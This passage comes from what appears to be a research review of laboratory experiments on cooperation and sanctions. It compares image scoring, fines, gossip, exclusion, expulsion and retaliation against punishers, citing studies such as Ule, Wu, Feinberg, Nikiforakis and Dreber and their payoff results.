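Ule and colleagues classified players by their decisions in the first 90 rounds, leaving out the last ten because behaviour changed as the end approached. Defectors passed regardless of whom they met, and altruists always helped. Cautious defectors helped only when their own record had become poor. Rewarders helped people who had often helped others and passed on the rest, while punishers also hurt some of those who had not helped. Some rewarders and punishers judged recipients by image scoring, and others by standing. The table gives average earnings per round in francs.

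| Strategy | Symbolic hurting | Harmful hurting |
|---|---|---|
| Defectors | 23.69 | 6.16 |
| Cautious defectors | 17.55 | 14.23 |
| Rewarders (image scoring) | 14.27 | 14.80 |
| Rewarders (standing) | 11.29 | 13.80 |
| Altruists | 4.79 | 7.51 |
| Punishers (standing) | None | 6.36 |
| Punishers (image scoring) | None | −5.39 |

Defectors earned the most when hurting was symbolic, because passing saved them the 200 francs that helping cost and enough donors helped them anyway. When hurting did real harm, defectors earned less than half as much as either kind of rewarder.

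Fines could have this effect while remaining rare because donors aimed them mainly at defectors. Donors hurt defectors in 12.8 percent of encounters when hurting was harmful, compared with 1.6 percent when it was symbolic. At 250 francs per fine, defectors lost an average of 32 francs each time they were recipients. Players were recipients in about half of the rounds, so defectors lost about 16 francs per round to fines, which accounts for almost all of the 17.5-franc drop in their earnings. Rewarders had good records, so donors seldom hurt them and their earnings changed little.

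The percentages that Ule and colleagues report imply that only ten of the 76 classified players in the harmful groups were punishers. Both kinds of punisher earned far less than the rewarders, who could pass when they met a defector, save the 50 francs and leave the fining to somebody else. The rewarders were therefore second-order free riders with respect to fines, even though they sanctioned defectors by refusing to help them.

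The fines also cost the groups a lot of money. Each fine destroyed 300 francs, 50 from the donor and 250 from the recipient. Donors imposed fines in 3.4 percent of decisions, so the average loss was about 10 francs per pair in each round. Each act of help created a net gain of 50 francs, or about 31 francs per pair in each round at the observed rate of helping. The fines therefore offset about a third of the gains from helping, without increasing the amount of help. This fits the prediction of Ohtsuki and colleagues that fines seldom raise average payoffs.

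Ule and colleagues conclude more favourably that even rare fines could protect cooperation by making it unprofitable to defect, since strategies that earn more should spread in the long run. But if people copied the highest earners, punishers would disappear along with defectors, and defecting could then become profitable again. Cautious defectors would also remain a problem, since they earned almost as much as rewarders.

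The reversal rests on few observations. Players in the same group affect each other's earnings, so the 140 participants provide only 14 independent cases, and some strategies did not occur in every group. When hurting was symbolic, defectors of both kinds together earned 20.96 francs and rewarders 13.28, a statistically significant difference in the five groups that allowed the comparison (p = 0.044). When hurting was harmful, defectors earned 10.20 francs and rewarders 14.50, but the difference narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold in eight groups (p = 0.068). The fall in the earnings of players who always defected also narrowly missed it (p = 0.086). The finding that donors hurt more often when it did damage has stronger statistical support (p = 0.027), and the evidence for the preference for passing does not depend on the earnings.

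Passing may also have hurt donors more than the payoffs of a single round show. Milinski describes an experiment in which six players met a seventh whom the experimenters had secretly told never to help. Players who refused to help this person were plainly justified, but others later refused to help them almost as often as image scoring predicts. These players also refused other people less often, apparently to make up for having refused the seventh player. If donors in Ule and colleagues' experiment faced similar reactions, they chose to pass even though it could damage their reputations.

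### Whether people punish those who wronged others

The players in these games withheld help from people with bad records, but they may have had different reasons for refusing help than for fining. Krasnow, Cosmides and colleagues (2012), in *What Are Punishment and Reputation for?*, compared two theories. According to the first, people punish to uphold their group's norms, so they should fine people with a reputation for cheating more heavily, whoever the victims were, and also refuse to cooperate with them. According to the second, people fine someone to get better treatment for themselves in a relationship they want to continue, and refuse to cooperate when they want to end it, so they should seldom do both to the same person.

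Krasnow and colleagues ran two studies with 93 and 119 students at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Each student played with four computer programs, believing they were people. In the second study, a student with 100 points could split them equally or hand them all to the partner, which doubled them to 200. The partner then returned either 100 points or only 25. A student who got back 25 could give up 15 points to remove 165 from the partner, leaving both with 10. The roles then switched, and the partner always handed over its points, so the student decided whether to share fairly.

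Before each game, the students learned something about their partner's reputation. In the first study, they saw how often the partner had admitted a willingness to cheat when nobody would find out. The more often the partner had admitted this, the less the students trusted them. Students fined 47 percent of the partners who cheated them, but a partner's reputation did not affect the likelihood of a fine.

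In the second study, students saw how their partner had treated them in an earlier game and how that partner had treated somebody else. They fined 64 percent of the partners who cheated them, and neither piece of information affected their fining. When they decided whether to trust a partner, they considered only how that partner had treated them.

Students who had fined a cheat had much higher odds of sharing fairly with that partner afterwards than students who had let the cheating pass, about 13 times as high in the first study and 11 times as high in the second. They cooperated with the cheats they had fined about as often as with partners who had never cheated them. Krasnow and colleagues conclude that people use fines to bargain with partners they want to keep.

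People may have a reason to pay to fine someone when they want to repair the relationship, but to save the money and refuse help once they have given up on it. This could help explain why the choice between fining and refusing help does not depend on price alone.

But the link between fining and cooperating could have other explanations. Some students may care more about fairness than others, and they would both fine a cheat and repay a partner's trust, while students who wanted only money would do neither. Students may also have felt that a cheat who had lost 165 points to a fine no longer deserved a refusal. Krasnow and colleagues consider it implausible that a theory of norm enforcement would treat punishment as clearing the offender's name, but people commonly accept that someone who has been punished for an offence can start again.

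Students could fine only partners who had just cheated them. The studies therefore show that a bad reputation did not increase the penalty for a personal wrong, but they did not test whether students would fine someone who had cheated only other people.

Donors can refuse help even to people who have wronged only others. Milinski reports an experiment with sets of 12 students, who played the helping game in two groups of six. For the public goods game, the experimenters regrouped them so that each new group contained three people from each of the old ones. A donor could therefore meet one free rider who had exploited the donor's own group and another who had exploited a different group. Donors treated both alike. Withholding help saves the donor money whoever the victim was, which may be why people are more willing to refuse help on behalf of strangers than to impose a fine.

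*Evidence of direct and indirect reciprocity in network-structured economic games* reports games in four rural Colombian communities in which people could pay to reduce others' earnings. In three of the communities, people with a reputation for selfishness were clearly more likely to have their earnings reduced, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.84. In the fourth, the correlation was 0.12 and too uncertain to show any pattern. The results from the first three look like punishment for a bad reputation, which Krasnow and colleagues did not find. But some players may have been fining people who had wronged them personally, since they lived in the same communities and somebody whom many neighbours consider selfish has probably treated several of them badly.

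### Whether people fine because they can do nothing else

If players rarely impose fines when they have other options, earlier experiments may have overestimated how much people want to fine others. *Do humans really punish altruistically?* (Pedersen, Kurzban and McCullough, 2013) makes this objection to the standard third-party punishment game, in which an onlooker can only fine the selfish player or do nothing. Because fining is the only action available, onlookers who answer carelessly or think the experimenter expects a reaction can increase the fines but never reduce them.

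They object to other features of the game as well. The victim normally learns what the onlooker did, so onlookers may impose fines to impress someone. Onlookers usually say in advance how they would respond to each possible division, from fair to selfish, which may suggest that their answers should vary. They also have to guess how angry they would be, and the anger they report may partly be envy of the selfish player's larger earnings.

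Pedersen and colleagues changed all of these features in an experiment with 315 students at the University of Miami. Everyone began with 5 dollars. A computer program, which the students believed was a person, then took either 4 dollars or nothing from one of the players. The student was either that player or a witness. In the next round, everyone received another 5 dollars, and the student could give the program money, do nothing, or pay 25 cents for each dollar taken away from it. The student knew that no other player would see the decision.

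Of the 61 victims who had lost 4 dollars, 21 paid to take money away, and 13 took at least 4 dollars, enough to cancel the gain. Of the 65 witnesses to the same act, 11 paid to take money away, and only two took 4 dollars or more. As a group, the witnesses did not fine significantly. Victims were angrier than people who had lost nothing. Witnesses were more envious than people who had seen nobody lose money, but no angrier. Another 45 witnesses began with 9 dollars, as much as the selfish player ended with. They felt less envy, and they also did not fine significantly.

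Pedersen and colleagues then described the same game to other people and asked what they would do as witnesses. In an online sample, 16 percent said they would take away at least 4 dollars, but only 3 percent of the real witnesses had done so. The online sample also expected to be much angrier than the real witnesses had been. This suggests that people overestimate how strongly they would react to a wrong against a stranger. However, a student sample is the closer comparison, because the real witnesses were students too. Only 6 percent of that sample predicted such a fine, and with samples of this size, a difference between 6 and 3 percent is weak evidence that people mispredict their own behaviour.

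We also can't tell from the results how much of the drop came from offering an alternative to the fine, because the experiment changed so much at once. Pedersen and colleagues acknowledge this, and they mention an earlier experiment that added the option of rewarding to the usual game, where onlookers still imposed small fines on players who gave nothing. Adding an option did not by itself eliminate third-party punishment, although other features of that experiment may have encouraged it.

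Pedersen later reached a similar conclusion with a different team. University of Colorado Boulder's *Humans might not be altruistic avengers after all, study finds* (2018) reports that, in new experiments, people were on average not inclined to punish those who mistreated strangers except under very specific laboratory conditions.

Defenders of third-party punishment can reply that onlookers in the standard game fine selfish players much more than fair ones, whereas careless answers would produce similar fines for both. The other players also expect onlookers to fine, and to fine selfishness more, which suggests that they recognize a shared rule. Pedersen and colleagues could still argue that onlookers vary their answers because they think they should, but that explanation has to account for third-party punishment in industrialized populations and small-scale societies, and among children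 as well as adults (Krasnow, 2016).

In *Looking Under the Hood of Third-Party Punishment Reveals Design for Personal Benefit*, Krasnow nevertheless rejects the idea that people punish for the good of the group, and proposes that onlookers punish to deter others from mistreating them too. On this view, the fines in the standard game are real, but the onlooker is less disinterested than the game suggests. Pedersen and colleagues also accept that people sometimes punish on behalf of others, so the disagreement is mainly about how often they do so for complete strangers, and why.

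The objection is much weaker for victims. A third of the victims in Miami paid to take money away, although they could have given money or done nothing. Students in Krasnow and colleagues' experiment fined about half or more of those who cheated them, although they could also withhold cooperation in the next round. Players in Rockenbach and Milinski's experiment also kept fining persistent free riders. Games that offer only fines probably overstate how common direct punishment is, but people also punish directly when they have other options.

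The students who only imagined playing the Miami game mostly expected to sanction indirectly. They typically said they would give money to a player who had taken nothing, but would neither give money to nor take money from a player who had taken 4 dollars. Their answers were similar whether the player had taken the money from them or from a stranger.

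## Laboratory comparisons of gossip and exclusion with fines

In the helping games described above, a computer showed donors how the recipient had treated others. In ordinary life, people who didn't witness an offence usually hear about it from somebody else. Some researchers have therefore let players send each other notes about free riders, and others have let players vote a free rider out of the group.

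### How gossip harms a violator

Gossip harms a free rider only if the people who hear it later treat the free rider worse than a contributor. *Four Puzzles of Reputation-Based Cooperation* (Giardini, Balliet and colleagues, 2021) describes two kinds of model in which this can happen. In models of indirect reciprocity, people can't choose whom they meet, so listeners can respond to a bad reputation only by refusing to help. In models of competitive altruism, people choose their partners, so someone with a bad reputation may not find one.

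Gossiping takes little more than time, and listeners may even gain from it, so second-order free riding (leaving punishment to others) should be less of a problem than it is with fines. But gossip works as a sanction only if listeners believe it and can act on it. Acting on it is harder in a public goods game, because a listener who contributes less hurts the whole group.

### Gossip and fines in one experiment

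Wu, Balliet and Van Lange (2016), in *Gossip Versus Punishment*, compared the two sanctions among 265 Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Participants played four rounds of a public goods game in groups of four, with new partners every round. Each player received 10 points a round, and the computer doubled all contributions and divided them equally among the group.

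Some players could gossip, some could fine, some could do both and some could do neither. Players gossiped by writing notes about any of the other three players, and each target's next group saw the notes at the start of the following round. A fine cost 1 point and took 3 from another player, who never learned who had imposed it.

Most notes reported what someone had contributed. Others passed judgement, such as "Probably kind of a jerk", written about a player who had given half. But not every note supported the norm. One participant ridiculed the player who had earned the least, which in this game meant the player who had contributed the most.

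Players contributed an average of 7.44 points a round when they could gossip and 6.38 when they could not, a difference that just missed statistical significance (p = 0.051). Fines made less difference, with players contributing 7.22 points when they could fine and 6.60 when they could not (p = 0.234). The effect of fines grew over time. In each of the last two rounds, players who could fine tended to contribute more, but neither difference was statistically significant.

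The sanctions had clearer effects on earnings. Over the four rounds, players earned 64.3 points with gossip and 55.9 without it, and 55.2 points with fines and 65.0 without them. Combining these averages with the differences that Wu and colleagues report between conditions gives the earnings for each condition:

| Players could | Total earnings | Fine points assigned per round | Notes sent per round |
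|---|---|---|---|
| Do neither | 63.3 | – | – |
| Only fine | 48.5 | 1.21 | – |
| Only gossip | 66.7 | – | 2.31 |
| Do both | 61.8 | 0.49 | 2.18 |

Gossip alone raised earnings by only 3.4 points compared with having no sanction, which could easily be chance. When players could already fine each other, adding gossip raised earnings by 13.3 points, mostly because they fined less. Players lost about 16.5 points over the game to fines and the fees for imposing them when they could only fine, and about 6 when they could also gossip.

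Fining fell by 60 percent when players could gossip (p = 0.031), close to the two-thirds drop that Rockenbach and Milinski found when players could refuse help. Fining did not displace gossip, since players sent about as many notes when they could fine as when they could not. Better behaviour probably explains only part of the drop in fining, because the average shortfall from a full contribution fell by less than a third, from 3.6 points without gossip to 2.6 with it. Fear of retaliation can't explain the drop, because fines were anonymous and no two players met again.

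After the public goods game, everyone played two rounds of a trust game without gossip or fines. An investor with 10 points could send any number of them to a partner, the computer tripled them, and the partner decided how much to return. Investors who had earlier been able to gossip sent 7.9 points, compared with 6.4 for the others (p = 0.025). Partners who had been able to gossip returned 40 percent of what they received, compared with 32 percent for the others (p = 0.020). An investor needs a third of the tripled points back to break even, so on average investors gained only from partners who had been able to gossip. Having been able to fine made no significant difference to the amount sent or the share returned.

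### What a fair comparison of costs would need

Gossip had several advantages in this experiment. Notes were free, while a fine cost the punisher a point. The game also lasted only four rounds, and fines might have raised earnings in a longer one, since re-mixed groups in Fehr and Gächter's experiment needed nine rounds before fines did so.

The effect of gossip on contributions is also uncertain. Many participants dropped out or never logged in, and the experimenters filled up to five of the 16 places in a session themselves. According to Wu and colleagues' supplement, these stand-ins always contributed 5 points and never gossiped or fined. Including the stand-ins' decisions in the analysis weakens the effect slightly (p = 0.062). Writing notes may also have made people more cooperative just by letting them communicate, whether or not they feared for their reputations.

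A fairer experiment would charge the same fee for a note as for a fine, and repeat the comparison at several fees, including zero. It would also measure how much the target loses in each case. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, a fine removed exactly 3 points, but the loss from a hostile note is unknown because it depended on how the next group reacted.

Price affects how often people fine. Baum and Richerson (2025), in *Cultural evolution in the laboratory*, had groups of ten students play a public goods game and leave written advice for the next group. Each student who punished took 10 cents from everyone who had contributed less than an amount the student set. When punishing was free, high rates of punishment persisted from group to group. In one series where it cost a cent, punishing died out after a few groups and then recovered to about five of the ten players. These students could also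 write messages, but they saw only group totals, so they could not gossip about particular free riders. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, gossip might have displaced fewer fines if fining had been free.

Fines take money from free riders and also show them that others disapprove. Masclet, Noussair and colleagues (2003), in *Monetary and Non-Monetary Punishment in the Voluntary Contributions Mechanism*, separated these effects with students in Indiana and Lyon. Some groups of four could fine each other under Fehr and Gächter's rules. Others could only assign each player up to 10 points of disapproval, which cost neither the sender nor the recipient any money. Masclet and colleagues call the effect of disapproval "indirect punishment," but this report treats the points as closer to direct punishment because they were an anonymous reprimand sent straight to the free rider.

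In the ten rounds before the sanctions began, players in both sets of groups contributed about 6 of their 20 tokens. Over the next ten rounds, contributions averaged 11.1 tokens with fines and 9.0 with disapproval. The two sanctions worked equally well for the first five rounds, but by the last round groups with fines contributed more. Disapproval raised earnings at once because it destroyed no money, while groups with fines needed several rounds to catch up. When Masclet and colleagues removed the sanctions, contributions fell in all 23 groups.

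Disapproval was much less effective when groups changed every round, with players contributing only 5.0 tokens. Players who received even one fine point tended to contribute more in the next round, but those who received disapproval points usually increased their contributions only if they got more than 15 of the 30 possible. No single person could assign more than 10, so one determined punisher may be enough to change someone's behaviour with a fine but not with disapproval.

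These results complicate the comparison between gossip and fines. Wu and colleagues' players could complain to others about a free rider at no cost, but they had to pay for a fine to show the free rider their disapproval. A condition with free reprimands would show whether players preferred to complain behind the free rider's back or chose gossip because it was cheaper.

### Gossip followed by exclusion

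People who hear bad gossip about someone can do more if they can exclude that person. Feinberg, Willer and Schultz (2014), in *Gossip and Ostracism Promote Cooperation in Groups*, tested this with 216 participants in nine sessions of 24. Everyone played three versions of a public goods game for six rounds each, in an order that varied between sessions. Players had 10 points each round and never met the same partner twice within a version.

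In the basic version, players could only contribute. In the gossip version, each player could also send a note about one group member to that person's next partners. In the third version, the people who received these notes could vote anonymously before the round began to exclude someone, and two votes were enough. The excluded player earned nothing that round, and the experimenters multiplied the contributions of the remaining three by 1.5 instead of 2.

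Under this rule, contributors lost no points by excluding a complete free rider. If three players contribute everything and the fourth contributes nothing, the contributors earn 15 points each and the free rider earns 25. If they exclude the free rider, they still earn 15 each, but the free rider gets nothing. If they exclude someone who would have contributed 4 points, each of them loses 2 points.

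| Version | Contribution in round 1 (of 10) | Total over six rounds (of 60) | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 4.9 | 17.5 | Falling |
| Gossip | 6.0 | 29.8 | Falling |
| Gossip and exclusion | 6.8 | 42.9 | Rising |

Players already contributed more in the first round, before anyone had gossiped about them or excluded them. Gossip alone didn't stop contributions from falling, perhaps because players who heard that a partner was selfish contributed less to protect themselves. With exclusion, contributions rose even though the totals count excluded players as contributing nothing.

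Players used more than 80 percent of their opportunities to gossip, and the further someone's contribution fell below the group average, the more notes others wrote about them. Groups were more likely to exclude people who were described more negatively in these notes, and they never excluded their highest contributors.

After sitting out a round, excluded players contributed 2.9 points more than they had before, while other players raised their contributions by 0.3 over the same period. Feinberg and colleagues conclude that exclusion made selfish players cooperate about as much as everyone else. Part of this large increase may have happened anyway, because low contributors had more room to improve and contributions were rising generally. Excluded players also contributed significantly less than others when they returned in the third round, and the differences in the fifth and sixth rounds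 were close to significant (p = 0.09 and 0.053).

Exclusion reduced earnings at first, as fines do, because smaller groups produced less. By the fifth round, individual players earned more with gossip and exclusion than in the other two versions, and by the sixth, so did groups as a whole. Players couldn't impose fines, so the experiment can't show whether fines would have done better than gossip and exclusion.

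### Votes to expel free riders

Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman (2005), in *Cooperation under the threat of expulsion in a public goods experiment*, let players use a harsher sanction, expulsion. Groups of 16 Brown University students played for 15 rounds and could see each other's contributions. After every round except the last, they could vote to expel people. Anyone who received votes from at least half of the group moved permanently to a second group, whose members had half as much money each round and could not vote. Each player who had voted for a successful expulsion paid 25 experimental cents, out of an income of 10 experimental dollars a round.

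Without expulsion, average contributions fell from 67 percent of players' money in the first round to 8 percent in the last. When the same students could expel each other, contributions started at 83 percent and approached 98 percent by the twelfth round. These groups expelled an average of 4.5 people. Four other groups played with expulsion twice and expelled fewer, an average of 2.25 people the first time and 1.25 the second. Average earnings were higher with expulsion, even counting the expelled players.

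Players could see how many votes each person had received, so a few votes served as a warning. People who received votes but stayed in the group raised their contributions, and more votes led to larger increases.

Expelling people also cost the voters more than the fee. Most expelled players had contributed something in their final round with the group, just over 6 dollars on average. If they had stayed and kept contributing that much, each would have earned every other member about 1.20 dollars a round, almost five times the fee for voting. Players who expelled a partial contributor therefore usually gave up money, unlike donors who refuse to help. A wish to save money can't explain the votes, although players may have expected an expulsion to frighten others into contributing more.

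Contributions dropped sharply in the last round, when no expulsion vote would follow. Cinyabuguma and colleagues infer that the threat of expulsion had kept players from learning to trust each other. Wu and colleagues, by contrast, found that people remained more trusting in a new game after gossip. However, the games differ too much for this comparison to show that gossip builds trust and expulsion prevents it. The players who faced expulsion twice also returned to high contributions as soon as the second game began.

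Some groups will pay for the power to exclude members. Dannenberg, Haita-Falah and Zitzelsberger (2020), in *Voting on the threat of exclusion in a public goods experiment*, let groups of five vote on whether to allow exclusion. A significant share of groups allowed it, even when this reduced everyone's income by a fifth, and support grew with experience. Dannenberg and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which players could exclude free riders only from a chat. Players did this, but it had little effect on contributions, which suggests that exclusion deters free riders mainly when it costs them money.

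### False and self-serving gossip

People who rely on gossip can punish someone innocent. In these games, players who fine someone have seen what that person contributed, but players who hear gossip have to trust the gossiper, who may be mistaken or may want to harm a rival. *Punishing or praising gossipers* notes that people may discredit others to improve their own reputations. Wu and colleagues' players had little to gain by lying, but they still made mistakes. One wrote that several people had contributed 11 points, although the maximum was 10.

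In *Gossip and competitive altruism support cooperation in a Public Good game*, Giardini, Vilone and colleagues (2021) measured how often players lied when their reputations mattered. At the University of Valencia, 160 students played two sets of ten rounds, with five minutes of messaging after each set. Players had to begin each message with "I know that" or "Someone told me that" and say whether a named player cooperated. Two randomly chosen leaders then picked teams for a final round. In half the sessions, only the team that contributed more received its earnings from that round.

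Sixty-two percent of the messages that began with "I know that" were true, and 22 percent were false. The rest concerned people the sender had never played with. Thirty-nine percent of the messages that began with "Someone told me that" misreported what the sender had last heard. Students may have used this wording to avoid responsibility for a lie. The true error rate could be higher, because a student who accurately repeated someone else's lie counted as truthful.

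People who contributed more also told the truth more often, but across both versions of the experiment, contributions explained only about 6 percent of the variation in truthfulness and did not significantly predict how often people lied. The link with truthfulness was clearer when teams competed. Giardini and colleagues conclude that free riders spread false information to make reputations less reliable, but the overall results give this only limited support.

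Trust can survive lies in gossip. In *Truth, Lies, and Gossip*, Peters and Fonseca (2020) had 320 people play trust games in which some could gossip about the others. Lies made up a sizeable minority of messages and were twice as common when gossipers competed, but competition had no discernible effect on trust. One reason may be that some lies were harmless. When gossipers were not competing, investors who met a trustworthy partner earned as much after an exaggerated message as after a true one, but less after a message that misrepresented the partner.

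Listeners also have some ability to recognize lies. *Is it costly to deceive?* reports that people are more inclined to believe honest gossip than dishonest gossip. People also treat gossipers better when they think the gossipers are honest, but those who are actually honest do not always benefit, so liars may face little punishment.

The amount of error that cooperation can survive depends on how people use gossip. When there are no fines in Ohtsuki and colleagues' example, people stop helping if more than a quarter of reputations are wrong. The rate of false messages in Valencia was close to that, but several messages can be more reliable than one. If three people independently report on someone and each is wrong 22 percent of the time, the majority is wrong only about 12 percent of the time. Three reports are no more reliable than one if they all repeat the same rumour. Choosing partners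 may also help. Giardini and colleagues cite a simulation in which cooperation survived unreliable messages even when half the population cheated, because people could avoid partners with bad reputations.

*Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) reports a less encouraging result from a preliminary simulation in which ten computer programs learned by trial and error whether to help each other. Their cooperation level was 0.73 when they shared reputations truthfully, but 0.47 when they could manipulate the information they shared. The programs had no special means of detecting lies. A comparison without gossip would be needed to show whether unreliable gossip was still better than none.

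In the group models of Wei and colleagues, wrongly giving someone a bad reputation threatens cooperation about as much as an accidental failure to contribute, but wrongly giving someone a good reputation can sometimes help. When almost everyone has a bad reputation and few people contribute, this second error gives others somebody they can help, and they can restore their own reputations by helping.

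## Experiments on retaliation against punishers and on their reputation

Most players in the games described so far could fine or gossip about a free rider without that person knowing who did it. When people confront a violator in ordinary life, the violator can see who they are and retaliate, and onlookers may also judge them. Economists have therefore let players retaliate against those who fine them, and psychologists have asked observers what they think of people who punish.

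### Games that allow retaliation

Nikiforakis (2004), in *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games*, added a third stage to Fehr and Gächter's game. Students at Royal Holloway, University of London, played in groups of four. They chose their contributions and fined each other under the usual rules, then saw who had fined them and by how much. Each player could then fine back only those people. Players received new identification numbers every round, so they could not take revenge for earlier rounds.

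Players retaliated against 25 percent of fines in groups that changed every round and 30 percent in fixed groups. In fixed groups, 41 percent of the retaliatory fines were larger than the original fine, and another 44 percent were the same size. The table gives average contributions out of 20 tokens.

| Groups | No fines | Fines without retaliation | Fines with retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-mixed each round | 3.6 | 10.4 | 5.0 |
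| Fixed | 3.5 | 14.8 | 8.4 |

The 5.0 is the average of three equally large sessions, although the working paper gives an overall figure of 3.8. The comparison with the middle column is rough because different students played that version, and they were more cooperative to begin with, contributing between 6 and 7 tokens even when nobody could fine anyone. Even so, contributions clearly fell when players could retaliate, dropping to about 3 tokens by the last round in fixed groups.

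Players who faced retaliation fined each other less often than Fehr and Gächter's players, even though they had more free riding to punish. Their fines also had less effect. In fixed groups, only 30 percent of the people fined then raised their contribution, compared with 89 percent in Fehr and Gächter's experiment. Compared with play without fines, fixed groups earned less in six of the ten rounds, and re-mixed groups earned less in nine. Nikiforakis (2008), in *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games*, reports the same pattern. Contributors became less willing to fine free riders, cooperation broke down, and groups earned less than those that could not fine.

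Fear of retaliation is the obvious reason for the drop in fines, but players may also have stopped fining because it wasn't working. In fixed groups, they seem to have tried to discipline free riders between the third and fifth rounds and then given up.

In *Punishment, counterpunishment and sanction enforcement in a social dilemma experiment*, Denant-Boemont, Masclet and Noussair (2007) varied what players learned about each other's fines. At the University of Rennes, 120 students played 20 rounds in fixed groups of four, with six groups in each of five versions. In one version, players had one chance per round to fine each other. In the other four, they then learned something about the fines and could fine again.

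| What players learned before they could fine again | Average contribution (of 20) | Fine points assigned per player per round |
|---|---|---|
| No second chance to fine | 15.5 | 1.5 |
| Who had fined the others, but not who had fined them | 16.2 | 1.0 |
| All fines | 10.6 | 1.0 |
| Only who had fined them | 7.2 | 1.1 |
| All fines, with five chances to fine | 9.9 | 4.1 |

A second opportunity to fine did not by itself reduce contributions, which fell only when players could see who had fined them. The drop was statistically significant when this was all they could see (p < 0.01) and marginally significant when they could see all fines (p < 0.10). Players who could see all fines also punished people who had not fined free riders. Such punishment could in principle solve second-order free riding, but its effect on contributions was small and not statistically significant.

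Players who saw only their own punishers contributed less than half as much as those who could fine once, yet assigned fewer fine points. This is hard to explain without some kind of deterrence. In this version, players who had fined more than average also assigned about half a point less in the next round for each point of retaliation they received.

When players had five chances to fine each other, fines destroyed about 41 percent of what they had earned from the contribution stage, before counting the fees. On average, players ended up with less than the 20 tokens they would have had if nobody had contributed or fined. In one group, a player who had contributed 12 tokens gave five punishment points to one who had contributed nothing. The free rider replied with one point, received three more, replied with two and received another two. Other players seem to have saved their fines for the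 last stage, when nobody could fine them back.

Retaliation doesn't always ruin cooperation. In *Counter-Punishment, Communication, and Cooperation among Partners*, groups contributed and earned more when their members could communicate, whether or not they could retaliate. The severity of the first fines also matters. Rockenbach and Wolff (2017) studied groups whose earnings carried over from one round to the next. In the few groups that kept cooperating for long, members fined cautiously and the people they fined did not retaliate. Groups whose members imposed heavy fines for low contributions in the first round often saw immediate retaliation, and they did badly in the long run.

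### How retaliation changes the price of a fine

The risk of retaliation works like a surcharge on the fee. The expected cost of imposing a fine is

fee + (probability of retaliation) × (loss if it happens).

In the earlier example, three full contributors earn 24 tokens each and a free rider earns 44. A contributor can pay 1 token to assign one point, which takes 4.4 tokens from the free rider, a fee-to-fine ratio of 1 to 4.4. If the free rider retaliates with one point 30 percent of the time, the rate in Nikiforakis's fixed groups, the contributor loses 2.4 tokens each time, or 0.72 on average. The expected cost of the fine rises to 1.72 tokens, and the ratio worsens to about 1 to 2.6.

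If the free rider retaliated with five points, the contributor would lose 12 tokens. At the same 30 percent risk, the fine would cost the contributor an expected 4.6 tokens, more than it takes from the free rider. Retaliation this large is less likely because it would cost the free rider 9 tokens, but a contributor who can't rule it out may decide not to impose the fine.

Refusing to help someone doesn't risk retaliation as long as that person can't tell who refused or why. But players in these experiments could neither refuse help nor gossip, so the results show that people fine less when they expect retaliation, but not whether they then turn to another sanction. Retaliation also can't be the only reason that indirect punishment displaces fines, since gossip displaced even anonymous fines in Wu and colleagues' experiment.

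### Fines against contributors

Some participants fine people who have contributed generously, which Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) call antisocial punishment in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*. Nicklisch and Wolff (2010) note that researchers have long known of such fines and that they are too common to ignore. Denant-Boemont and colleagues point out that the frequency of such fines depends on who takes part in the experiment.

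Revenge may explain some of these fines. A free rider who receives an anonymous fine can suspect the contributors and fine one of them in the next round. When players in Rennes could not see who had fined them, they targeted people who had fined others heavily, apparently guessing that these were the people responsible. Anonymity may therefore protect punishers less than it seems to, and some fear of retaliation could remain even in the standard game.

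Fining contributors also doesn't improve behaviour. In the Rennes experiment, people who had contributed less than average gave more in the next round when they received more punishment points, but people who had contributed more than average did not.

Denant-Boemont and colleagues describe an experiment by Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman in which players could fine each other twice. Before the second round of fines, players learned whether others had aimed their first fines at high or low contributors, but not whom they had fined. The heaviest fines then went to people who had punished high contributors, and contributions and earnings rose. But people who had punished free riders were also fined more than people who had not. Punishers may thus become unpopular even when they punish people who deserve it.

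### Whether punishing pays

Dreber, Rand and colleagues (2008), in *Winners don't punish*, examined how much punishers earn. They paired 104 students from the Boston area for repeated games, with a 75 percent chance of another round after each one. A player who cooperated paid 1 unit to give the partner 2 units in one version and 3 in another. A player who defected gained 1 unit and took 1 from the partner. Some players could also punish, paying 1 unit to take 4 from the partner.

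| Benefit of cooperating to the partner | Cooperation without punishment | Cooperation with punishment | Punishment as a share of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 units | 21.2% | 52.4% | 7.6% |
| 3 units | 43.0% | 59.7% | 5.8% |

Players cooperated more when they could punish, but they did not earn significantly more on average. Individual earnings depended heavily on how players responded when a partner defected. The highest earners usually defected in return, while the lowest earners were more likely to punish. In the version with the smaller benefit, none of the top five players ever punished. Players who were more likely to punish a defection when they met one earned less, so the difference does not seem to come from luck in meeting better partners.

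Defecting in return resembles indirect punishment because the player stops giving the partner a benefit, but it also takes 1 unit from the partner, so it isn't purely a refusal to help. A player who defects gains 1 unit and one who punishes loses 1, so punishing leaves the player 2 units worse off per round than defecting, even before the partner responds. Some partners then punished back, and both players did badly.

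*When Punishment Pays* (2013) objects that Dreber and colleagues' result follows from their design. With only two players, withdrawing cooperation penalizes only the person who defected, so a fine adds less than it would in a larger group. Players also had to choose between cooperating and punishing, whereas in a public goods game they can contribute first and fine others afterwards.

The point about pairs seems sound, and it limits what the experiment can show about public goods. It also suggests that people can do without fines where they can withhold cooperation or help from one person at a time, as Dreber and colleagues' players and donors in the helping game could. Bone, Wallace and colleagues (2015), in *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment*, found a similar result in pairs where one player could punish more powerfully than the other. A defecting player was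 most likely to start cooperating if the partner cooperated. Punishing the defector as well brought no further benefit and sometimes provoked retaliation.

In *The Long-Run Benefits of Punishment* (2008), Gächter, Renner and Sefton replied to the broader claim by arguing that most experiments had ended too soon, because groups pay for many fines at the beginning and benefit from them later. Engelmann and Nikiforakis explain in *In the long-run we are all dead* (2012) that Gächter and colleagues let fixed groups play for 50 rounds, and that groups whose members could fine each other contributed more and earned more than groups without fines. In Bryner's *Threat of Punishment Works, Study Suggests*, Gächter says that once free riders know others will punish them, the threat is enough and people rarely have to carry it out. But in the last round, average earnings dropped sharply, according to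 Discover magazine, partly because players could punish with impunity.

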